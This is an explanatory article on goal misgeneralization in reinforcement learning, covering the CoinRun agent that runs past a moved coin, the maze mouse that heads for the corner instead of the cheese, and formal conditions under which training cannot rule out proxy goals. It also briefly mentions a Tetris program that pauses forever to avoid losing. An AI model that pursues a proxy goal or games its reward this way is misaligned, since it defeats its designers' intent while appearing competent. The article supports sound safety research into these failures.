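# Why trained agents pursue simple correlates of reward, and how this leads them to the wrong goal

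## Policies, rewards, features and distribution shift

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which conditions change after training and an AI agent keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. Its best-known agent, trained on the video game CoinRun, ran to the end of the level and often skipped the coin after the experimenters moved it. Another agent in the paper, a mouse in a maze, is easier to reason about.

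A simulated mouse was trained to find cheese in a maze and earned a reward for reaching it. A program generated a new maze for each level, but during training the cheese was always in the upper right-hand corner. After training, the experimenters put the cheese in random places. The mouse still found its way through mazes it had never seen, but it went to the upper right-hand corner instead of to the cheese.

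### Policy, reward and return

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, in this case a picture of the maze, and takes an action, such as moving one cell to the left. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. In modern systems the policy is a neural network. It takes in the picture's pixels and outputs a probability for each possible move, and the program picks a move at random according to those probabilities. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how its output depends on its input. Researchers often use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably, according to OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an online introduction to the field.

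A reward is a number that the environment gives the agent after an action. An episode is one run, which in the maze ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or time runs out. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses an eight-by-eight maze where the step that reaches the target has a reward of +1, every other step has a reward of −0.1, and the episode is cut off at 200 steps. A mouse that reaches the target on its tenth step has a return of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. One that reaches it on its thirtieth step has a return of −1.9, and one that never reaches it has a return of −20.

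Many set-ups also shrink later rewards using a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview, gives an example with γ = 0.99 in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore favours short routes even where individual steps carry no penalty.

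The mouse has to cope with a great many mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The training distribution is the list of all possible levels together with how often each one turns up in training. What reinforcement learning tries to maximise is the expected return over that distribution, which Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write as

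V(π; Λ) = E_θ∼Λ [V(π; θ)].

Here π is the policy, θ is a level, Λ is the distribution of levels, and V(π; θ) is the policy's expected return in that level. A level that never appears has no weight in the average. The mouse never trained on mazes with cheese in the lower left corner, so its behaviour in those mazes did not affect its score.

### How training changes the policy

Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse with proximal policy optimization, or PPO, an algorithm from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which make an action more probable if things went better than expected after it and less probable if they went worse. The algorithm runs the current policy for a while and records every observation, action and reward. It then changes the parameters in the direction given by the average,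 over all recorded steps, of

∇ log π(a | s) × Â.

The first factor is the change in the parameters that would make action *a* more probable in situation *s*. The second, the advantage, estimates how much better *a* turned out than the policy's usual choice in *s*. The update makes the action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

To judge whether an action went better than expected, training uses a second network, the critic, alongside the policy network, which is called the actor. The critic takes the same observation as the actor and outputs one number, its estimate of the return still to come. It is trained to match the returns that the agent goes on to collect. Suppose the critic outputs 0.5 for a mouse at a certain junction. The mouse turns right and reaches the cheese on its second step, collecting −0.1 + 1 = 0.9. Ignoring discounting, the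 advantage is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so training makes turning right at similar-looking junctions more probable. Once the critic outputs 0.9 there, the same success gives an advantage of zero and no longer makes turning right more probable.

PPO adds a limit on the incentive to change the policy in one round of updates. Its objective stops improving once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, typically a fifth. For example, if an action starts with probability 0.30, raising it past 0.36 doesn't improve the objective further until the agent has collected new experience.

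The critic does not choose the mouse's actions. It influences the actor only through the advantage, and a trained agent can run without it. The mouse's actor and critic shared their image-processing layers, but each had its own output and training target, so they may come to depend on different features of the image.

The update also includes no information about what the reward was for. When the mouse turns right and reaches the cheese, training makes "right" more probable given that picture, which shows both the cheese and the corner.

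### Features and shortcuts

A feature is any property of the input that a network can compute and use, such as the position of the cheese or the direction of the upper right-hand corner. A feature is spurious if it predicts the reward in the training data, or the correct label in a classification task, but does not determine it. The corner is spurious because the reward always arrived there during training, but depends only on the cheese.

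The standard examples came from image recognition, before anyone studied the problem in agents. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for cows on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and not cow. Most photographs of cows contain grass, so a network can do well on them by detecting grass.

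To measure the effect on more than two or three photographs, Beery and colleagues used camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras fixed in one spot in the wild. Their data set had 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten of the places. It named the wrong animal in 19.06% of other pictures from those ten places and in 41.04% of pictures from nine places it had never seen. The overall mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably does not explain the gap.

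It is harder to say how much of this comes from the background. When Beery and colleagues cropped every picture to the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% at the familiar places and 19.56% at the new ones. Some of that improvement may reflect a larger animal in the frame. Even with most of the scenery gone, the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new places. Lighting and camera angle also differ from place to place, and cropping does not remove those differences. The experiment is therefore firm evidence that recognition gets worse in new surroundings, but weaker evidence that the background alone is the cause. *WildIng* (2026) tests a wildlife-recognition model on these images and on pictures from the Serengeti to study shifts between regions.

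Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many such cases under the name "shortcut learning". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on new examples of the same kind as the training data but fails on examples of a different kind. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a network has in effect memorised its training examples and fails on any new ones. The usual test, on a random held-back part of the data, catches overfitting but misses shortcuts, because the spurious feature is just as useful there.

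Their toy demonstration has the same structure as the maze. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with that arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons could appear anywhere, because it had been relying on location. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have fitted the training pictures. Nothing in those pictures favours shape over the other two, although a person would say the task was about shape.

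When two solutions both fit the data, the network learns the one favoured by its inductive bias, which includes everything in its design and training method that favours one solution over another. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors all over the image, could not have taken the location shortcut. Inductive bias also includes simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to fit data with simple functions when complex ones would fit too.

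### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the kinds of situations an agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards. Moving the cheese out of its usual corner is a distribution shift. So is changing how the environment responds to actions, for example by making the mouse slide two cells instead of one. A new maze with the cheese in the usual corner is not a shift, because it comes from the same generator as the training mazes.

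A distribution shift can be just a change in how often the agent meets familiar situations. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the maze, the cheese is usually in a corner during training and occasionally elsewhere, but after the shift it is often elsewhere. A policy that fails when the cheese is not in a corner loses very little return during training but a great deal after the shift.

Agents can fail under distribution shift in two different ways, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both with a single agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. During training, an expert character visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. If the experimenters turn the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the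 map. This is a loss of capability, not goal misgeneralization. Goal misgeneralization occurs when they leave the view alone and replace the expert with a character that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still steers competently around the obstacles, but it follows the new character and collects one penalty after another, scoring lower than if it had stood still.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, but they emphasize a shortcut reward function, meaning that the agent behaves as though it had been given a different reward. Its errors are therefore more elaborate than a classifier's. A classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows mislabels a cow on a beach, whereas a mouse that has learned to head for the corner of a maze plans and follows a long route to the wrong place, and does so more reliably the better it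 is at mazes.

### What "goal" means, and when the reward is at fault

In this literature, saying that the mouse has the goal of reaching the corner means that its behaviour appears to aim at the corner. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, and they state that this requires neither an inner representation of the goal nor a desire to reach it. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour. Brown and Young also use behaviour to measure preferences. They put two objects in a maze, run 100 episodes, and count how often the agent reaches each object first.

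Langosco and colleagues tried to define goal-directedness precisely. They computed how probable a recorded path through a grid would be if the agent were heading for some particular cell with occasional random moves, and how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed table of reactions to whatever was in front of it. They tested this on paths they had scripted. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the target's former location was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers watch what the agent does and propose a goal that fits.

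The intended goal is what the agent is rewarded for in training, here reaching the cheese. A proxy goal is a different goal that leads to much the same behaviour in training but not in all other conditions, here reaching the corner. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent fails to achieve the intended goal in new conditions but stays competent and acts as if it were pursuing a proxy goal. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions, which Langosco and colleagues do not. Without this condition, a mouse that could not reach the cheese even with a little retraining would count as having the wrong goal, even though its problem is a lack of ability.

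Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with reward misspecification, in which the reward itself reinforces the wrong behaviour. For example, Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it could never lose, which counted as success by the measure its designers had chosen.

Misspecification and goal misgeneralization can produce the same behaviour in the maze. Suppose two designers both want the mouse to fetch cheese. One rewards touching the cheese, and the other, knowing that the cheese is always in the corner, rewards reaching the corner. The two rewards are identical throughout training, so the two mice may turn out identical as well. If the cheese is then moved, both mice still walk to the corner. The second mouse collects full reward because its designer specified the wrong thing. The first collects nothing, although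 the reward it received in training was always correct. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two faults by whether the unintended behaviour scores highly on the reward function, as it does under misspecification, or poorly, as it does under goal misgeneralization.

A designer who corrects the reward formula helps the second mouse only if training also includes mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. The first mouse needs those mazes too, and the reward has to be correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but they concede that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these rare cases, and an agent can then have both faults at once.

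## The CoinRun experiment and what its agent learned

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left side of a level and has to get past lava, saws and monsters to reach a coin. It belongs to Procgen, OpenAI's suite of arcade-style games with levels generated by a program. Researchers use Procgen to measure how well agents handle levels they have never played, so an agent that does well has learned more than a fixed sequence of moves. Langosco and colleagues needed such agents because an agent can misuse its skills in new conditions only if those skills still work there.

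### Moving the coin

Collecting the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Every other step gives 0, so the agent gets no reward for moving further along the level, and if it dies, it loses only the chance to reach the coin. In the training levels the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained with PPO for as long as the mouse did, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Its network received the current frame of the game as pixels and kept no memory of earlier frames.

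The trained agent reliably reached the coin at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at a random reachable place in each level and let the agent play without further training. It still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It picked up the coin only if it ran or jumped into it by chance. Agents trained from different random initial parameters behaved the same way.

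A CoinRun agent can also fail because it can no longer play the game. Langosco and colleagues give an example in their conference slides, where they change the contrast of the image the agent sees. When they scored test episodes, they counted an episode as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin and reached the end of the level.

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a blog post that accompanied an early version of the paper, described the same result under the name "objective robustness failure". They also tested a CoinRun model that another team had trained and published, and it ran past the moved coin too. This check is a little weaker than it looks. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the published model, pointed out in the comments that it had trained on the original CoinRun,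 while the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which looks slightly different. The model therefore faced new graphics as well as a new coin position. Hilton nevertheless had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a different network. They trained agents from ten random starting points, kept the best-performing parameters from each run and tested them on 1,000 episodes. Agents that had trained with the coin at the end again ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. They did so even though their network had a memory component, which suggests that the original agent didn't miss coins merely because it keeps no record of them once they are out of view. Shah and colleagues describe their published videos of these agents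 as cherry-picked, so the average rewards are better evidence.

### The mouse in the maze

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggested the maze experiment, and Langosco and colleagues carried it out by altering a Procgen game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later rebuilt it with simpler mazes of a fixed size and called their version "Cheese in the Corner".

The mouse went wrong in the same way as the CoinRun agent, but the two tasks require different behavior. A CoinRun level runs from left to right, so an agent can get far by moving right and jumping at the right moments. The mouse starts in the lower left corner of a maze with exactly one route between any two squares, so it often has to go left or down for a while to reach the upper right. In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi pointed out that navigating to a corner is considerably more complex than always moving right.

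Langosco's team also trained agents that learned other kinds of wrong goals, in a game with keys and chests and in a maze where the agent had to choose between colour and shape. They looked most closely at what the CoinRun agent had learned.

### What the critic valued

Several goals could explain why the agent runs to the right-hand end. It might be heading for the wall that always stood beside the coin, or going as far right as it can, whether or not there is a wall. It might also be somewhat attracted to coins, but too weakly to turn back for one.

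Langosco and colleagues first examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates total future reward. They recorded its output for 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. If the critic had learned that the reward was for reaching the coin, its output would have been high when a coin was within reach in the middle of a level and low at an end wall with no coin beside it.

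Langosco's team also mapped how strongly each pixel of an image influenced the critic's output. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the maps were noisy, and the team accepted that the coin might still affect the output somewhat. An earlier post by jbkjr and Langosco had followed the critic's output through a whole episode with a moved coin. They thought it plausible but not certain that the output responded to the coin, and it responded far more strongly to the approaching right-hand wall.

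jbkjr and Langosco analysed the other team's published model. In ordinary levels, the coin seemed to raise the model's estimate of the return, and one internal feature seemed to detect coins. When they repeated the analysis on levels where the coin had been moved, it generally no longer raised the estimate, and several features responded to coins along with saws or coloured ground. The network may have learned to detect coins only in their usual surroundings. But Hilton noted that jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels to choose which features to examine, so a coin feature might still have affected the estimate but been too weak in those levels to be selected.

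### The permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues tested what the actor had learned by letting the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back after overshooting, while one that just moves right should keep going. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right.

In a typical episode, the critic's output peaked at about step 35, when the agent stood immediately to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. The agent then walked on, away from that spot. The critic's proxy goal was to be at the wall, which differed from the actor's proxy goal of moving right.

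Langosco's team attributed the difference to different inductive biases in the actor and the critic. The difference may arise because the two have to output different things. The actor outputs a move, and in training "right" was a good move almost everywhere, so a policy could do well by favouring it in every picture and using the picture's details mainly to avoid hazards. jbkjr and Langosco called this an action-space proxy, meaning a simple pattern of actions that does not correspond to any simple object in the image.

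The critic cannot use that shortcut, because it outputs an estimate of return, not a move. The correct estimate rises as the agent gets closer to the coin. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, a reward of 10 is worth about 9.5 at a distance of fifty steps, and the estimate must also allow for the chance of dying on the way. To estimate this accurately, the critic needs some visible sign that the end is near, and a tall wall that appears in every level works well. This account fits both findings, but it is an interpretation. The wall experiment establishes that the proxies differ, but the reason is less certain.

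The actor learns from advantages that the critic helps to calculate, but training did not bring the two into line because their proxies conflict only beyond the wall, where no training level let the agent go. Everywhere else, moving right also brought the agent closer to the wall. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They warn that even if the critic had learned to value coins correctly, the actor might still have learned only to move right.

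### Did the agent really ignore the coin?

An agent that runs through a level collects many coins by accident, so the number it collects is weak evidence that it was seeking them. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline, even when the coin had been at the end of every training level. Taken at face value, this means that seeing the coin had some effect on the agents' behavior, so it is too strong to say that they ignored it completely.

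Shah and colleagues also made the coin invisible, and their agents obtained nearly the same average reward as when they could see it. The replication did not clearly show that the coin attracted agents, whatever its effect in the original experiment.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) made a third comparison. They trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way as Langosco's team and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. They also wrote a simple program that could not react to coins and chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving diagonally down and right. It collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, 3.63 percentage points less than the trained agent.

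With 50,000 levels, an advantage of that size is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of levels, but it does not prove that the agent was seeking coins. The program also could not detect monsters or lava, so it may have collected fewer coins because it died or got stuck more often, an explanation that Armstrong and colleagues consider plausible. They also show the trained agent repeatedly jumping against the right-hand wall while a coin is in plain view behind the agent. Their paper promotes a proprietary algorithm that they compare with this agent, so they had some interest in the agent doing poorly, but their finding agrees with the other two.

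The invisible-coin test is the better way to settle the question because it changes only whether the agent can see the coin, not how skilled it is at the game. The percentages from Armstrong's team cannot be combined with the baseline from Langosco's because the two teams calculated their baselines differently. The three comparisons are consistent with the coin having a small effect on the agent's movements, but none suggests that the agent was heading for the coin.

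### A network that responded to both cheese and corner

The maze allows a cleaner test. When the only route to the cheese branches off from the route to the corner, the mouse cannot collect the cheese on its way to the corner.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied fifteen mouse-controlling networks that Langosco's team had trained. The networks differed in how much the cheese had moved around during training. For the first, the cheese was always in the top-right square. For the others, it could be anywhere in a region at the top right, with one network for every size from two by two squares to fifteen by fifteen. Mini's team concentrated on the five-by-five network, so their main results concern a mouse that had seen the cheese in slightly different places.

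They ran this network in 10,000 mazes and kept 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the five-by-five region and the route to it split from the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In others it passed the turning and went towards the corner, and in a few it reached neither. A mouse that pursued only the corner would have had no reason to take the turning to the cheese.

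Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese: from the cheese to the corner, from the turning to the cheese in a straight line, and from the turning to the cheese along the path. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of the three distances was larger. The effect of straight-line distance is strange, because the mouse has to walk the path even if the cheese is just behind a wall. Mini's team concluded that seeing cheese nearby activated the mouse's pursuit of it. They were more confident about the effect of path length than about that of straight-line distance, since the distances tend to rise and fall together.

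They then looked inside the network. Halfway through it, the network represents the maze as 128 grids of numbers, each sixteen by sixteen. In eleven of these grids, high values appeared at the position of the cheese. To test whether the mouse used this information, Mini's team replaced the numbers in those eleven grids with the numbers the network produced for another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the turning changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%.

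When Mini and colleagues set a single value in one grid to +5.5, the mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. The method worked less well for places far from the route to the top right. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all eleven grids, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

The corner had its own influence on the mouse. Mini's team recorded how the network's internal values changed when they altered a maze so that its path reached further into the top right. Adding that difference to the network's values in other runs made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. Subtracting the corresponding difference for cheese made it less likely to go for the cheese. Both edits still worked when combined. The team's control was only partial, though. Adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse more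 likely to go for the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it avoid the corner.

This network had therefore learned to pursue both the cheese and the corner, not just the corner, and the layout of the maze affected which one it went to. The networks with the least varied training did learn the corner instead of the cheese. According to Mini and colleagues, those trained with cheese in one square or in a two-by-two region did not pursue cheese outside the five-by-five region at the top right.

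### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

In these experiments, people watched an agent and judged that it was still competent but pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues wanted to replace such judgments with a calculation of goal-directedness. They took the method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which examines when it makes sense to describe a system as having a goal.

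Orseau and colleagues compare describing a system as a device, by listing what it does in response to each input, with describing it as an agent, by naming something it is trying to achieve. Some systems fit one kind of description much better. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it "wants to reach the ground" does not. AlphaGo's policy network picks Go moves directly from the board, and saying that it wants to win is far shorter than describing it as a device, which would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heating when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

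The calculation compares how probable a recorded path τ would be under each kind of description. The probability under the agent description, p_agt(τ), is an average over possible goals. The probability under the device description, p_dev(τ), is an average over possible tables of reactions. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

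Langosco's team defines a policy as showing goal misgeneralization if it gets a low reward in the new environment and p_agt is on average greater than p_dev for the paths it takes there. The same calculation gives the goals that best explain those paths.

Langosco's team tried this on a grid of twenty by twenty squares. Any square the agent could reach was a possible goal. A device could react only to the kind of square directly ahead, such as an empty square or a wall. Both agents and devices could make occasional errors, and the calculation averaged over all error rates. The team then scripted four kinds of path. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means the description explains the path better.

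| Scripted path | Agent: −log p_agt | Device: −log p_dev | P(agent given path) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, path leads straight to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New start, path wanders at random unless it meets the memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to its new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

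In the first row the two logarithms differ by 15.1, which makes the path more than three million times as probable for an agent as for a device. This is because a shortest route may have to turn in the middle of an open area. An agent heading for a particular square has a reason to turn there, but a device has an empty square ahead of it both before and at the turn, so it has no cue for when to turn.

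The second row is the wrong goal, which the method correctly classes as goal-directed. The third row is the lost skill. Here the device description fits better, but by a much smaller margin, about fourteen to one, and it predicts the path no better than guessing. The path consisted of up to fifty random moves in four possible directions, and the negative logarithm of the probability of guessing fifty such moves is 50 × log 4, or about 69. The method therefore separated purposeful movement from random movement. None of the scripted failures was a competent habit, such as following a wall all the way round a room, which is harder to tell apart from a goal.

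Langosco and colleagues acknowledge two limits besides the calculation that large environments would require. It is hard to say in advance which goals an agent might have and how likely each one is. Classifying every system as an agent or a device also leaves no natural place for a system made up of several agents. They ran the test on scripted paths, so the table has no score for the CoinRun agent itself.

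The answer also depends on what the observer knows and can calculate, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative. If the observer counts any computer program as a device, some devices will contain a planner and a goal. A device can then imitate any agent, with a description that is longer only by the fixed amount needed to describe the planner. The distinction between agents and devices is sharp in the grid world largely because the devices there are so limited.

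Shah and colleagues' definition provides a more direct test for lost skill, which is whether a little extra training would enable the agent to achieve the intended goal. Armstrong's team provide some evidence that it would in CoinRun. They trained an agent for another 100,000 steps using a reward for collecting coins that their algorithm had worked out, and the agent then collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. Since the original training lasted 200 million steps, this suggests that the agent already had most of the skill it needed.

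### Is "move right" a goal or a habit?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still object to the word "goal". On this view, the CoinRun agent presses right because training made that action more probable for nearly every image it sees. The sceptic would say that the agent never wanted to get anywhere, and that calling its behaviour a goal adds nothing to this explanation.

Several observations support the sceptic. The agent went through the permeable wall and kept going, so it treated no place as the end. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues, it jumped endlessly against a solid wall. A program that moved right at random collected almost as many coins as the agent did. In the terms of Orseau and colleagues, "press right and jump over hazards" and "get as far right as possible" are about equally simple descriptions of the agent, so it resembles the thermostat.

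The usual reply is that "goal" is meant only as a description of behaviour. jbkjr and Langosco say they use the word in the sense of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The AlphaGo example shows why this can be reasonable even for a system that only reacts to what is in front of it. Langosco and colleagues also don't claim that their agents search through possible plans for one that serves an inner objective. Researchers call this kind of search "mesa-optimization", and goal misgeneralization can happen without it.

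This reply answers the objection that talk of goals reads desires into a network, but it leaves open whether "goal" predicts the agent's behavior any better than "habit". A level where the agent had to go left for a while to reach the right-hand end would help test this. An agent with the goal of reaching the end should take the detour, while one with a habit of pressing right should get stuck. The published CoinRun tests did not include such a level. The agent does time its jumps and avoid monsters, so it has more than a blind habit, but it could do both by following a rule for moving right safely.

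The case for saying the mouse has a goal is much stronger. To reach the corner, the mouse regularly has to turn away from it, and a mouse that always moved up and right would soon get stuck in a dead end. The network that Mini and colleagues studied also represents the position of the cheese, and changing that representation can send the mouse somewhere else.

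## Why training reward cannot tell some goals apart

In training, a CoinRun agent that ran to the right-hand end of every level collected as much reward as one that looked for coins, whether one calls running right a goal or a habit.

### Two rewards, one result

If the cheese is always in the corner during training, a designer who rewards touching the cheese and one who rewards reaching the corner may end up with identical mice. They must if both networks start with the same parameters and the program draws the same random numbers for both. The mice then make the same first move and receive the same reward, so the first update is the same, and so is every later one. The trained networks have identical parameters, so examining them could not reveal which reward produced which.

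More training of the same kind does not separate the two goals, because a cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse would get the same score in every maze with the cheese in the corner.

The two rewards can differ at individual steps and still favour the same behaviour. One might give 1 for the cheese and discount later rewards, while the other gives 5 for the corner and deducts 0.1 for each step. The shortest route to the corner is best under both. Once a mouse takes that route in every training maze, its return from the cheese reward cannot rise any further, so training has nothing left to correct, even if the mouse is in effect aiming for the corner.

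### What has to be true before an agent learns the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training and diverge from it afterwards.

Without the first condition, the agent tends to memorise sequences of moves. It then fails at everything in new levels because it lacks skill, not because it has the wrong goal. The second condition follows from the agent's success in training. An agent that collects plenty of reward must be pursuing something that correlates with reward in the training levels. If that also correlates with reward everywhere else, pursuing it does no harm.

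Both conditions held for the mouse that Mini and colleagues studied, yet it usually took the route to the cheese when the two routes split. When the conditions hold, an agent can learn a wrong goal, but it won't necessarily do so.

Langosco's team consider the conditions easy to meet, since almost every real task requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. They think whether an agent learns the wrong goal depends mostly on inductive bias. The first condition also means that varied training can contribute to the failure. The CoinRun levels varied enough to give the agent skills that carried over to new levels, but the position of the coin did not vary.

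### Levels that distinguish two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned this idea into a definition that applies to one level at a time. Write R for the intended reward and P for the proxy reward, and let V_R(π; θ) and V_P(π; θ) be the expected returns of policy π in level θ under each. The level is non-distinguishing if

argmax_π V_P(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V_R(π; θ).

The left side is the set of policies that maximize the proxy, and the right side is the set that maximize the intended reward. The formula requires every policy in the first set to belong to the second. In a level that meets this condition, an agent that maximizes the proxy also maximizes the intended reward, so training there never discourages it from pursuing the proxy.

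The definition of a non-distinguishing level requires only that an agent pursuing the proxy also earn full intended reward. Imagine a maze where the cheese lies on the only route to the corner and the episode continues after the mouse eats it. A mouse heading for the corner eats the cheese as early as possible, so the level is non-distinguishing. A mouse that eats the cheese and then sits down also earns full intended reward but never reaches the corner. This second mouse does not affect the classification, because the definition is meant to identify levels that discourage the proxy, not levels that discourage the intended goal.

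A distinguishing level is one where pursuing the proxy can cost intended reward. Abdel Sadek's team attach a size to the cost. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy π that is optimal for the proxy satisfies

V_R(π; θ) < max_π′ V_R(π′; θ) − C.

This means the policy's return is more than C below the best possible return in that level. If the best possible return in a maze is 0.95 and a mouse can go perfectly to the corner without ever touching the cheese, the maze is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.95. Every level belongs to one class or the other when C is zero, but with a larger C, a level belongs to neither if pursuing the proxy reduces the return only slightly, for example by causing a short delay.

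Because this definition uses the word "some", training on a distinguishing level may not correct a corner-seeking mouse. For example, an open room might have several equally short routes to the corner, one of which crosses the cheese. The room counts as distinguishing because a corner-seeking mouse might take a route that misses the cheese. But a mouse that happens to prefer the route across the cheese loses no reward, so training in that room doesn't correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore call these levels "possibly" distinguishing.

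*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally defined goal-directedness but left open what counts as low reward. The constant C also fills this gap by specifying how much reward an agent has to lose before its behaviour counts as a failure.

### How rare distinguishing levels can be too rare

Real training data may include a few levels that distinguish the goals. Let α be their share of the training distribution and β their share after training. The dangerous case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1, so that levels that were rare in training become the most common ones afterward.

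Training also stops before it reaches perfection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues represent this with an optimisation error ε. They assume that training may return any policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. Their Theorem 1 concerns returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

If α ≤ ε, then some policy comes within ε of the best training return, but after the shift it is optimal for the proxy and falls more than βC short of the best intended return.

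The proof builds such a policy. Let it pursue the proxy in every level, and in the distinguishing levels let it do so in a way that costs more than C. In the non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, by definition. In the distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, because returns run only from 0 to 1. Those levels make up a share α of training, so

best training return − training return of the proxy policy ≤ α × 1 ≤ ε.

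After the shift, the same policy loses more than C in a fraction β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

With α at 1%, pursuing the proxy therefore lowers the average training reward by at most 0.01. Suppose the best policy averages 0.95 whether the cheese is in the corner or elsewhere, because even a good mouse needs time to reach it. A mouse that always goes to the corner also averages 0.95 when the cheese is there, but 0 when it is elsewhere. Its training average is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, which is 0.0095 below the best. Training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum could still produce this mouse. If the cheese is always elsewhere after training, the mouse's average drops to 0.

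Training that got within 0.005 of the optimum would exclude the proxy policy. Whether training excludes a proxy depends on α multiplied by the proxy's average loss in the distinguishing levels. The theorem sets that loss to 1, the worst case. If a proxy loses only 0.1 in each distinguishing level, those levels could make up a fifth of training and the proxy policy would still be within 0.02 of the best. So an α greater than ε does not guarantee that training excludes the proxy.

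In the CoinRun and maze experiments where the target never moved during training, α was zero. The theorem therefore applies when ε is zero, so even perfect optimisation would not have ruled out the wrong goal.

### Possible does not mean likely

The theorem shows that training might return a proxy-seeking policy, but not how likely this is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterise the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model inductive bias. The cheese-seeking mouse is also within ε of the best return, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one mouse rather than the other.

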